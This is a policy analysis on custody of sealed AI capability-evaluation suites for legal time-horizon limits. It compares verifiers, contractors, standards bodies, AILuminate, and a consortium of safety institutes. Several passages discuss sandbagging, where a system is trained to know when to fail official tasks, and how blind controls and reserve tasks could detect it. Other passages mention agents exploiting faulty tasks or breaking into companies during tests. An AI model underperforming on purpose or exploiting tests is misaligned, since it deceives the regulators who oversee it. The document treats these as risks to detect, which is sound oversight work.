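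The greater difficulty for a binding score is that developers choose the verifier. If three licensed verifiers, each with its own suite, would put the same system at 36, 41 and 44 hours, a developer facing a 40-hour limit would want to hire the first, even if all three were honest. The state could prevent this by assigning verifiers at random or making them all use one suite. Random assignment would leave the result partly to luck. A common suite would require some other body to hold the tasks and supply them to the verifiers, so licensing would no longer settle who has custody.

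Even voluntary licensing is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on checking AI systems and found that 90 provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. It found the most explicit arrangement for outside certification in Dubai's international financial centre, where the data protection commissioner accredits the certifying bodies under existing powers. California's law would at least give an agency some experience judging evaluators before it had to rely on one for a binding result.

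### The danger of depending on one supplier

The main objection to contracting is that the state may become dependent on one supplier. After a few years, the contractor's staff know which tasks tend to break, how to set up the tools around a model and why earlier scores came out as they did. Rivals cannot match that knowledge when the contract comes up for renewal, so the existing supplier can raise its price or resist changes to the method. If the supplier fails, or if a developer buys a stake in it, as Meta did with Scale AI, the agency may have no replacement. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could build such benchmarks "over and over again" to give the government a testing capacity in any field. An agency that accepted such an offer without owning the tests would risk this dependence.

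Defenders of contracting reply that the state should own the tasks, use several suppliers and write handover duties into every contract. State ownership lets the agency keep using the suite after a supplier leaves, which removes the supplier's strongest bargaining position. It does not transfer the staff's knowledge, so the handover has to include working notes, repair records and time with the people who ran the tests. The old and new contractors should also test a few of the same systems side by side, so that the agency can find out why any scores differ before the new contractor's results have legal effect.

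Few organizations can do the work, which makes it harder to have several suppliers. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that having more evaluators would also protect the public against cuts to a safety institute, which could otherwise become a "single point of failure". They suggest that public bodies provide shared tools, negotiate access to models on evaluators' behalf and, for a time, take on some of their legal liability. Help with liability could matter a good deal to small firms. Fathom reports that liability is largely unresolved when a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. AI agents have already broken into outside companies during contracted tests.

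Supporting a second supplier would cost money in years when one could handle all the tests. An agency could divide the work by field, with one contractor writing cybersecurity tasks and another writing machine-learning tasks, and have each check a sample of the other's work. Both would then have regular income, and either could take over more of the suite if the other left. The agency would still need a technical team that understands the tasks well enough to notice poor work and supervise a handover, but this team could be smaller than one that built and ran the suite itself.

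## The case for standards bodies

Two honest testers with different task suites can put the same system on opposite sides of a legal limit. Other industries usually deal with such disagreements through a written standard that requires every tester to measure the same thing in the same way. The main international publishers of standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on AI. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards for the EU's AI Act.

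If a standards body defined the time horizon, developers, governments and critics could argue about the measurement before anyone had a score to defend. The choice of reference worker alone could decide whether a system is legal. A committee would have to settle the definition by a known procedure and answer objections. Groups without products to sell can take part. ANEC, which represents European consumers, helped draft the first AI Act standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

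Standards can also be used across borders. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a developer might face the same test method in dozens of markets. ISO's members are national standards organizations, so no single government can abolish a published standard or rewrite it after an election, as it could with a task suite held by its own safety institute.

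However, the EU does not automatically accept international standards. It prefers to build on them, but it asked for a new one on quality management because the aims and definitions of the existing ISO/IEC standard did not match those of the AI Act.

### How a standard is made

ISO and IEC follow much the same path as CEN and CENELEC:

1. Proposal. A national standards organization or another eligible body suggests a subject. At ISO and IEC, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and several must name experts to do the work.
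2. Working group. The experts write a draft. They are supposed to contribute as individuals, although many work for companies that the standard will affect.
3. Committee drafts. National members send comments and the group revises the text. The aim is consensus, which means that nobody keeps up a serious objection to an important point. It does not require unanimity.
4. Enquiry. National members collect public comments and vote on the draft, normally over 12 weeks.
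5. Final vote. Members accept or reject the finished text, normally over eight weeks. ISO needs two-thirds of participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight.
6. Publication. The standards organizations sell the text. CEN and CENELEC members must also adopt it nationally and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it.

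ISO's own estimate for the whole process is about three years.

### From a standard to a legal presumption

A harmonised standard supports a particular EU law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first sends a request identifying the legal requirements the standard should cover. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings but do not draft the standard. Once the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

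That reference creates a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must treat a company that follows the standard as meeting the requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. A company may comply in some other way, but then it must prove that it meets the requirements.

EN 18286, which covers the procedures a company uses to manage the quality of its AI systems, is the first AI Act standard to get this far. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that companies following the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act. Because it deals with company procedures, EN 18286 offers little guidance on measuring what a system can do.

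A horizon limit would also need a different legal device, because the presumption helps a company show that it has met a duty, whereas a horizon score would determine whether the duty applied at all. A legislature could adapt the presumption by treating a score as correct if an approved laboratory had followed the standard, unless the developer proved it wrong.

The EU has not begun using standards bodies for the most capable models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. The Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

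### Why the tasks cannot go in the standard

Standards bodies publish what they write, and a sealed task loses its value once a developer has read it. More people see the text at each step from working group to publication. If a draft horizon standard included a forty-hour task in an annex, developers' employees on the committee could study it long before the limit took effect. Anyone else could buy a copy later, as they can with EN 18286, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists for sale.

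In Europe the law also favours disclosure. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified giving the public access to those in dispute. The same argument could be made for disclosing tasks written into such a standard. JTC 21's parent organizations face pressure to be more open. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, raised the transparency of their AI work with the Commission (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

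Metrology, the science of measurement, has long separated written methods from the physical samples that laboratories use to check their results. ISO publishes methods for measuring the carbon in steel but does not make the samples. Producers such as NIST make them, measure their carbon content carefully and sell them with a certificate, as certified reference materials. A laboratory applies the method to a certified sample, and if its result agrees with the certificate, it has grounds to trust its result on a customer's steel. ISO also writes the rules for producers, who must show that their samples are uniform and stable.

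The same division would work for a horizon suite:

| Subject | In the public standard | With the holder of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Formula, success rate and error bars | Records of each attempt |
| Human times | Who counts as a skilled worker and how many must attempt each task | The times for individual tasks |
| Tasks | Fields, range of lengths and minimum number at each length | Instructions, environments, answers and scoring code |
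| Security | Who may see a task and how to log access | The access logs |
| Replacement | How closely a new set must agree with the old one | Both sets |

Task suites differ from steel samples in two ways. A steel certificate can state the carbon content openly, but a suite's answers must stay sealed because AI systems could learn them. Proficiency tests, in which an organizer sends laboratories samples and withholds the correct values until they have reported, are a closer comparison in this respect. Tasks also vary much more than steel: two samples from one batch are nearly identical, while two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. A holder could therefore follow every rule in the standard and still build a suite that gave higher or lower scores than the last one. The standard would have to require the holder to run several AI systems on both suites and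 report the difference in scores.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

MLCommons, an industry association that publishes AI benchmarks, writes a public method and holds secret test items. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and privacy, and grades the chatbot on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. A working group open to anyone agreed on the design by consensus (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons published the definition of each category and the guidance for marking answers.

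Three outside suppliers wrote most of the prompts. MLCommons chose them from more than 25 candidates, six of which it invited to submit full proposals. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals, and a seventh managed the process without scoring. The suppliers had to write new prompts, and MLCommons owns everything they delivered, including the data describing each prompt, so it avoided the uncertainty over ownership that surrounds Scale AI's work for the US government.

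*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suppliers worked under strict non-disclosure terms and that MLCommons did not share the prompts broadly with working-group members. The benchmark's many contributors include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, who could therefore help decide what counts as a privacy violation without knowing which questions their employers' systems would face. The separation was incomplete, because fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism.

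MLCommons divides the prompts into three sets. A practice set of 12,000 helps developers find weaknesses. Anyone can read a tenth of it, and the rest is available on request. MLCommons uses an official set for grading, which is the same size, drawn at random from the same pool, and kept confidential. It can also rotate prompts from a reserve into the official set, which is valuable because testing exposes prompts to whoever hosts the chatbot. Trask and colleagues used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed to try out sealed testing hardware.

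MLCommons also conceals parts of its scoring system, which uses several AI models to judge the answers. A developer with the same models could use them to filter its chatbot's answers and earn a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

AILuminate is good evidence that an industry body can write rules in the open while restricting who sees the test. But its grades have no legal effect, and developers want high ones. Under a horizon limit, some developers would want low scores, and a practice set drawn from the official pool would be dangerous because they could use it to teach a system what the tasks look like and when to fail. The reserve would still be useful. MLCommons uses it to look for systems that do suspiciously well on the official prompts, whereas a horizon custodian would look for systems that do suspiciously badly on the official tasks and better on the reserve.

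A reserve of long tasks would also be expensive. One as large as the official set would double the cost of timing people on the tasks. The two sets might also differ in difficulty. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts in each category, enough for random selection to produce two sets of similar difficulty, but with twenty tasks of forty hours each, chance could make one set much harder than the other.

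### Three years for the first AI Act standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. That October their technical boards adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and any draft that passed the enquiry could skip the final vote. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

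CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the Commission's request, and the other standards it had requested were still in development.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The regulation cites the late standards as a reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. A horizon limit that depended on an unfinished standard could easily be postponed too.

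A single standard on time horizons might move faster, because JTC 21 was working on about ten subjects at once and METR has already published a method. But the committee would also have to fit a new project into its agenda. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 CEN and CENELEC stopped registering AI proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until they had dealt with the enquiry on the requested standards. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 35 JTC 21 standards still under development.

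Agent tasks need to be set faster than that. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. Even at the slower rate, horizons would double nearly six times in 41 months. If the best system had a one-hour horizon when the Commission sent its request, the best system at the end would have a horizon of about 58 hours, and tasks chosen at the start would be far too short to measure it.

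### Sending only the method through committee

Supporters of standards bodies can reply that a committee never needs to approve the tasks themselves. The formula and the success rate can stay the same whether a task takes one hour or forty. ISO already separates rules from contents in some fast-changing fields. Its standard for currency codes, such as USD and EUR, defines how the codes work, and a maintenance agency adds or withdraws individual codes without a new vote on the standard. A task holder could have similar authority to replace tasks that are no longer useful.

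This answers most of the objection about speed, but methods also need correcting. If a binding standard had contained METR's curve-fitting mistake, a regulator might have had to keep using a formula it knew to be wrong until the committee amended it. The EU's emergency procedure could make this worse, because when a draft skips the final vote, comments from the enquiry are left until the next version. That may be tolerable for a standard on company procedures, but it would be hard to defend for a formula whose result could get a product banned.

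The law could give a regulator power to make urgent corrections, subject to later review by the committee. The AI Act has a related fallback. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Commission can consider writing "common specifications" itself if a harmonised standard is late, although it should first take account of any delay due to technical complexity. Either power would save time but give up some independence from government.

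A currency-code agency also works in public, so banks notice its mistakes, but only the task holder and anyone it admits can see that a sealed task is broken or unusually easy. The standards committee could require outside checks, but it could not do them by circulating drafts and collecting comments, as it normally does. If MLCommons or an ISO secretariat held the tasks, it would need the same vetted staff, secure computers and inspection as a regulator or contractor, because its open procedures would guard against mistakes only in the method.

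## The case for an international consortium of safety institutes

Developers sell their most capable systems in many countries at once, so countries with their own sealed suites would often test the same system separately. Ten governments already discuss testing methods through a network of safety institutes. If they held one suite together, each could attach its own legal consequences to the same score.

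The first advantage of a consortium is that its members would share the work. Timing three people on each of fifty forty-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours. Split among ten members, that would be 600 hours each, or five tasks. Small countries would gain most, because a country with only a handful of specialists could not build a suite alone.

A shared suite would also prevent conflicting results. If two countries had the same limit but different tasks, a system could fall below the limit in one and above it in the other. Its developer would then cite the lower score in every court, and would have good reason to seek its first licence wherever the tasks gave low scores. With a common suite, governments could still compete for developers by setting a more generous limit, but anyone could see that difference in the published law, whereas outsiders can't see that a country's secret tasks are unusually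 hard.

Pooling also gives some protection if a government presses its own institute to favour a national company. Suppose three institutes each measure a system and the consortium takes the middle score. If their honest results are 42, 43 and 44 hours, an institute that falsely reported 30 would lower the middle score by at most an hour. A single national custodian that made the same false report would lower the official score by at least 12 hours.

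### The network today

The institutes founded their network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. The British government announced these changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

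The new name describes the mandate fairly well. Members compare methods, run joint exercises and write guidance, but they do not license or certify anything. The network is not based on a treaty and, as far as its published documents show, has no staff, premises or legal personality of its own. It probably could not own a task suite or sign a contract to protect one. One member would have to hold the tasks for the others under its national law, and its ministers could order it to stop sharing them.

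Members also have national aims. In February 2026 NIST, the parent body of the American institute (then called CAISI), said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), did not appear until July 2026. It advises outside evaluators on choosing and running existing tests but does not cover agent evaluations or how to build a test, the two subjects a time-horizon custodian would need most. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will get particular attention in the next round.

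### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. In the first, a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results for two of the benchmarks.

| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) |
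|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics gap came from differences in how each institute's code picked out the model's final answer and how much text the model could produce. The three teams found this by exchanging code and logs and reading the transcripts together. A single institute might never have noticed such a fault in its own setup, so this part of the pilot supports a consortium.

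The reading gap, by contrast, arose because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave only basic ones. None of the teams had made a mistake, but a consortium would have to set the amount of such preparation in advance. Otherwise, the institute that put in the most effort would determine whether a system crossed the limit.

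In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which covered cybersecurity and ten languages. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, France contributed its own cybersecurity benchmark. This seems to be the closest the members have come to sharing non-public tasks.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, and the United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each language. Nearly all were public benchmark tasks that the team adapted for agents, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Participating institutes translated the tasks and the simulated tools into eight languages. Singapore then ran the tests on its platform, and the institutes marked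 the results in their languages.

This way of sharing would be dangerous for a sealed suite. A translator needs the full task and its tools, so several governments ended up with complete working copies. That did no harm in 2025 because most of the tasks were already public.

The UK led the cybersecurity strand, with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two openly available models on two public benchmarks of 40 and 79 tasks. All three institutes began with the same settings and ten attempts per task. Each then changed different settings, such as the amount of text an agent could process or the randomness of its output. The exercise therefore shows how settings affect results, but it doesn't measure how much two institutes' results would differ if both ran the same agent test in the same way. The pilot remains the better evidence on that, although its tests were much simpler.

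The agent results still suggest where such disagreements would come from:

- Chance. On the larger benchmark, one model solved 57% of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. For the other model the figure was 49%.
- Marking. In the fraud and leaks strand, two AI models judged the agents' behaviour alongside human markers. Depending on the language, they disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks in one case and 23% to 41% in the other.
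- Faulty environments. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

Dividing up the analysis may also have caused an inconsistency. The statistical chapter reports that greater randomness hurt the performance of the model labelled E and left F unaffected, but the list of key findings reverses the two. AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, repeats the version in the key findings. This is a small slip in a research report, but a developer would use a similar one to appeal a binding result. The consortium would therefore need one editor with authority to check and correct everyone's work.

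*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also recorded each member's role in all three exercises. Only Singapore and the UK ran models every time. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs, and it is unclear from the published records whether this was their choice. Taking a middle score helps only if at least three institutes can run the whole suite independently, so a ten-member consortium might in practice rely on a few of them.

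### How chemical weapons laboratories check each other

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has solved a similar problem for physical samples. It oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, and relies on national laboratories to analyse samples from inspections and suspected attacks. A wrong result could lead one government to accuse another of a grave crime, so the OPCW uses several checks.

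1. Proficiency tests. About twice a year, one laboratory prepares samples containing undisclosed chemicals and another marks the answers. The laboratories taking the test have 15 days to identify the chemicals. To become a "designated laboratory", a candidate needs the top grade in at least two of its last three tests and no worse than the second grade in the other. Reporting a relevant chemical that is not there means failing.
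2. Split samples. When the OPCW sends a sample away for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must examine it. The inspected country may keep a portion for itself.
3. Blind controls. The OPCW's own laboratory sends out extra samples, some clean and some containing a chemical it has added. The laboratories do not know which samples are real.

A 2018 dispute shows both the value of blind controls and the trouble they can cause. After the nerve agent attack on former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical weapon, BZ. The OPCW replied that its staff had put a BZ precursor in a control sample. The laboratory had correctly detected the precursor, but someone who knew only part of the result could present it as evidence of a cover-up.

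Proficiency tests would carry over to AI with little change. Before an institute could run binding tests, it would have to measure several openly available models and get scores close to the reference scores. Singapore's institute would have failed such a test with its first mathematics result in the pilot, and it could have fixed its code before the error harmed any developer.

Blind controls would also be useful. A coordinator could send an institute several AI systems under code names, including one that the coordinator had trained to underperform. If the institute accepted that system's low score as genuine, it would learn that it could not yet detect sandbagging. An AI system would be harder to disguise than a vial, because it may name its maker or write in a recognizable style.

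The comparison with chemical samples is weakest when it comes to splitting. Someone who takes part of a chemical sample leaves less behind and may have to break a seal, but a software task can be copied without changing the original. Seals and inventories are therefore very little evidence that nobody has copied the suite, and every institute with a full copy is another place it could leak from. The consortium could instead give two institutes different halves of the suite, with a few tasks in common to check that their scores agree. A leak at one institute would then spoil only about half the tasks, but each score would be less precise because it would be based on fewer tasks.

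The OPCW also needs less secrecy. Its laboratories can publish their methods and practise them openly, because knowing how a laboratory detects nerve agent does not change what a sample contains, whereas knowing the tasks in a sealed suite can change the score. For the same reason, a developer could not keep some of the tasks for its own analysis, although an inspected country can keep part of a chemical sample. If a score were disputed, a second institute would have to repeat the test, and the developer would have to trust that institute.

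### The interruption of September 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The US official called this the policy for "every new frontier model" and said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

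It is less clear how much access AISI lost. Its director had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company had given only to US organizations. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testers outside the United States, but the other reports do not describe so broad a block. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

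Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access was restored 17 days after Politico's story. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear from his statement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He also warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

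### Whether a treaty would keep the models coming

These events may show that any consortium depends on the government of the country where the developers are based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. A request, without any new law, seems to have been enough to affect AISI, the best-funded institute of its kind. If no organization outside the United States has a model, the other nine members could hold an excellent suite but have nothing to test. The American institute could run the tests for them, but the consortium would then depend on a single member, whose government has the largest stake in the companies' success.

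The interruption can also be read as an argument for a stronger consortium, since AISI was vulnerable because its access rested on goodwill. Under a treaty, the United States would have promised to let the consortium test American developers' systems. Cutting off a member would then be a public breach, and the treaty could specify the consequences. A treaty could also create an organization with its own legal immunities that could own the tasks and employ the people who guard them.

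The chemical weapons treaty supports this only in part. It obliges members to accept inspections, but the US Senate approved it in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. The US law implementing the treaty also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and any member can withdraw with 90 days' notice. National security was the White House's reported reason for holding back models in September, and it is the exception a government would be most likely to demand in an AI treaty. A treaty would make cut-offs rarer and more embarrassing, but it probably could not rule them out.

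The Senate's condition suggests a compromise. The consortium could test American systems inside the United States. The American institute would run the sealed tasks while staff from the other institutes watched. The models would stay under American control, although the tasks would have to enter the country. Even this would need Washington's agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in September for "a single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

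The other members would have some leverage without a treaty if they passed matching laws that barred the sale of untested systems. If the White House then asked a developer to withhold a model from testers, the developer could not sell it in the EU, Japan or the rest of the group, and would have a strong commercial reason to get the request lifted. AISI had no such leverage in September because British law does not make release depend on a test. These laws would do little about a system that a developer used only inside the United States, even if the other members thought it was very dangerous.

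## Who can build the tasks and keep them current

A custodian has to keep making tasks after it finishes the first suite, because AI systems improve until they solve nearly everything in it, some tasks turn out to be faulty, and others become known. A body that built an excellent first suite would still be a poor custodian if it lost its budget or its best people a year later.

### How quickly a suite wears out

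METR's public records give the best picture of the work involved. METR released its second suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, less than a year after the first became public. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and altered 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The dropped and altered tasks made up 40% of the original suite. Typical faults were confusing instructions, errors in the scoring code and unintended shortcuts.

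Long tasks are the hardest to supply. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one METR task that takes a human programmer about eight hours. The programmer must write custom code for graphics chips to handle trade executions without losing any of the program's functions. The second suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In the first suite, it had timed people on six of the 14.

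Even with twice as many long tasks, the results were imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to just over 12. If the law had set a limit of 8 hours, nobody could have been sure whether the model exceeded it.

Systems soon caught up with the new tasks as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could already do almost all of it. In March METR (2026) explained that saturation made the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting its curve-fitting mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had changed those of older models less. By May METR was warning that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable.

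METR has since extended the range, and published new measurements on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

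Both accounts are second-hand, and the full title of METR's post adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Still, the accounts suggest that the best systems are now roughly at a forty-hour limit, which the January suite could not have tested.

### When tasks become too long to time

If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a forty-hour horizon would reach about 400 hours in a year. A single attempt at a 400-hour task would take one person ten weeks of full-time work, and more funding would not shorten that. Having three people attempt each of fifty such tasks would take 60,000 hours, or $6 million at an assumed $100 an hour.

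A suite also needs tasks much longer than the horizon it measures, because the curve can be fitted only if agents fail some of them. For a 400-hour horizon, the longest tasks might take one person 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of work. By the time that person finished, the best system's horizon would have grown nearly sixfold. Limits of several hundred hours would therefore have to rest mostly on experts' estimates of how long people would take, which a developer could dispute more easily than recorded times.

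A fixed legal limit makes the job easier. A regulator enforcing a limit of 40 hours needs to know whether a system exceeds it, but doesn't need to know whether the system's true horizon is 400 hours or 900. It could concentrate on tasks of perhaps 10 to 160 hours and leave the most advanced measurements to researchers. It would still have to replace tasks that broke or leaked, and it would need longer tasks if the legislature raised the limit, which seems likely once ordinary products had passed it.

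### Keeping scores comparable after a change

Replacing tasks can change a score even when the system stays the same. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes on the first suite to 214 on the second. Under a three-hour limit, the new tasks alone would have moved the model from permitted to restricted. METR thinks these tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them, so a binding suite would need one.

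Testing the same systems on both suites would reveal such a shift, but only while those systems are still available. METR re-estimated fewer than half of its earlier models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. A custodian could avoid this by keeping its own copies of several openly available models and testing them on every new suite.

The software used to run the tests can also affect the results. In the same update, METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. On the first suite's tasks, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 after the move, and METR found that o3's task scores were significantly higher under Vivaria. On the enlarged suite, the two programs gave almost the same result for o3, 116 and 119 minutes. A new custodian that inherited the tasks but used its own software would need to make this comparison before issuing a binding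 score.

### How many people the work needs

One way to estimate the number of staff is to look at auditing in other industries. Stein and colleagues counted the public employees who collect or judge audit evidence in seven American regimes, then scaled the figures to an American AI industry with revenue of $25 billion.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical share of staff |
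|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

The study estimates the number of audit staff for AI by dividing another industry's audit staff by its revenue in billions of dollars, then multiplying by 25. Aviation has 1,822 audit staff and $63 billion of revenue, or about 29 people per billion. This gives 723 people for AI, which the study widens to a range of 600 to 900.

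The nuclear cybersecurity estimate shows how fragile this method is. The study could not find the size of the American market, so it took global spending on cybersecurity in the energy sector and applied a series of assumed shares to reach $0.36 billion. It then scaled a few dozen people up to more than a thousand. The appendix is also inconsistent, because 36 staff in a $0.36 billion market is 100 people per billion dollars, but the study uses about 67. Using 100 would make the AI equivalent 2,500 people, well above the range in the table.

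The larger weakness is that revenue is a poor guide to the number of tests needed. If AI revenue grew tenfold while the same six companies released the same number of models, the estimated number of auditors would also grow tenfold. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry size does not necessarily track the demand for audits, and they call their figures rough approximations. The staff counts are also partly based on guesses about how agencies divide their employees among duties.

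The figures also leave out people who develop the audit method. This omission may be small for aircraft, but a task suite needs writers, programmers and hundreds of human attempts before the first test. However, the AI estimate covers every kind of audit, and a horizon suite would be only one.

The study's second estimate is more relevant here. Stein and colleagues asked 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many staff it would take to audit one model. They expected that within one to three years, if the risks were high, audits in a category that includes METR's autonomy evaluations would need 10 to 100 people for a month. Simple automated benchmarks would need one to three people for a week.

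If eight models a year required testing, running the suite would take 7 to 67 full-time staff by the first estimate. Even seven would be demanding for an organization that must also write and time new tasks.

### What existing bodies have

AISI has the strongest public resources of the bodies that could do this work, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts at about an eighth of AISI's budget. The European Commission counted more than 125 staff in its AI Office in 2025, but their duties also include policy, research funding and enforcement, so only some of them could work on a suite.

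METR is much smaller than AISI but better funded than CAISSI. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. METR had also secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. That equals seven years of CAISSI's allocation, although the commitments may cover several years of spending and so are not directly comparable with an annual budget. At METR's top advertised salary, CAISSI's entire annual budget would pay about twenty people and leave nothing for computers or task writers.

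METR seems to be limited more by talent than by money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its funding. METR warns on its results page that its limited capacity can delay measurements or make it skip a release. In one version of the page, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. Unlike a research organization, which can choose which models to measure, a licensing authority would have to test every system the law covered.

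METR's staff also have other work. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic has offered "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers to six METR staff, about a sixth of the workforce that Business Standard reported. A government contract would need to reserve named staff for the suite, or updates to the tasks could suffer whenever a more urgent investigation came up.

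This shortage weakens the argument that a regulator could solve the problem by paying more. A new agency would probably recruit from METR, AISI and the few commercial evaluators, so for the first few years it would mostly move existing experts from one organisation to another. Contracting has the same limit if several governments approach the same suppliers. The number of experts grows only when someone trains new task writers, for instance by pairing experienced programmers from other fields with people who have watched agents exploit faulty tasks.

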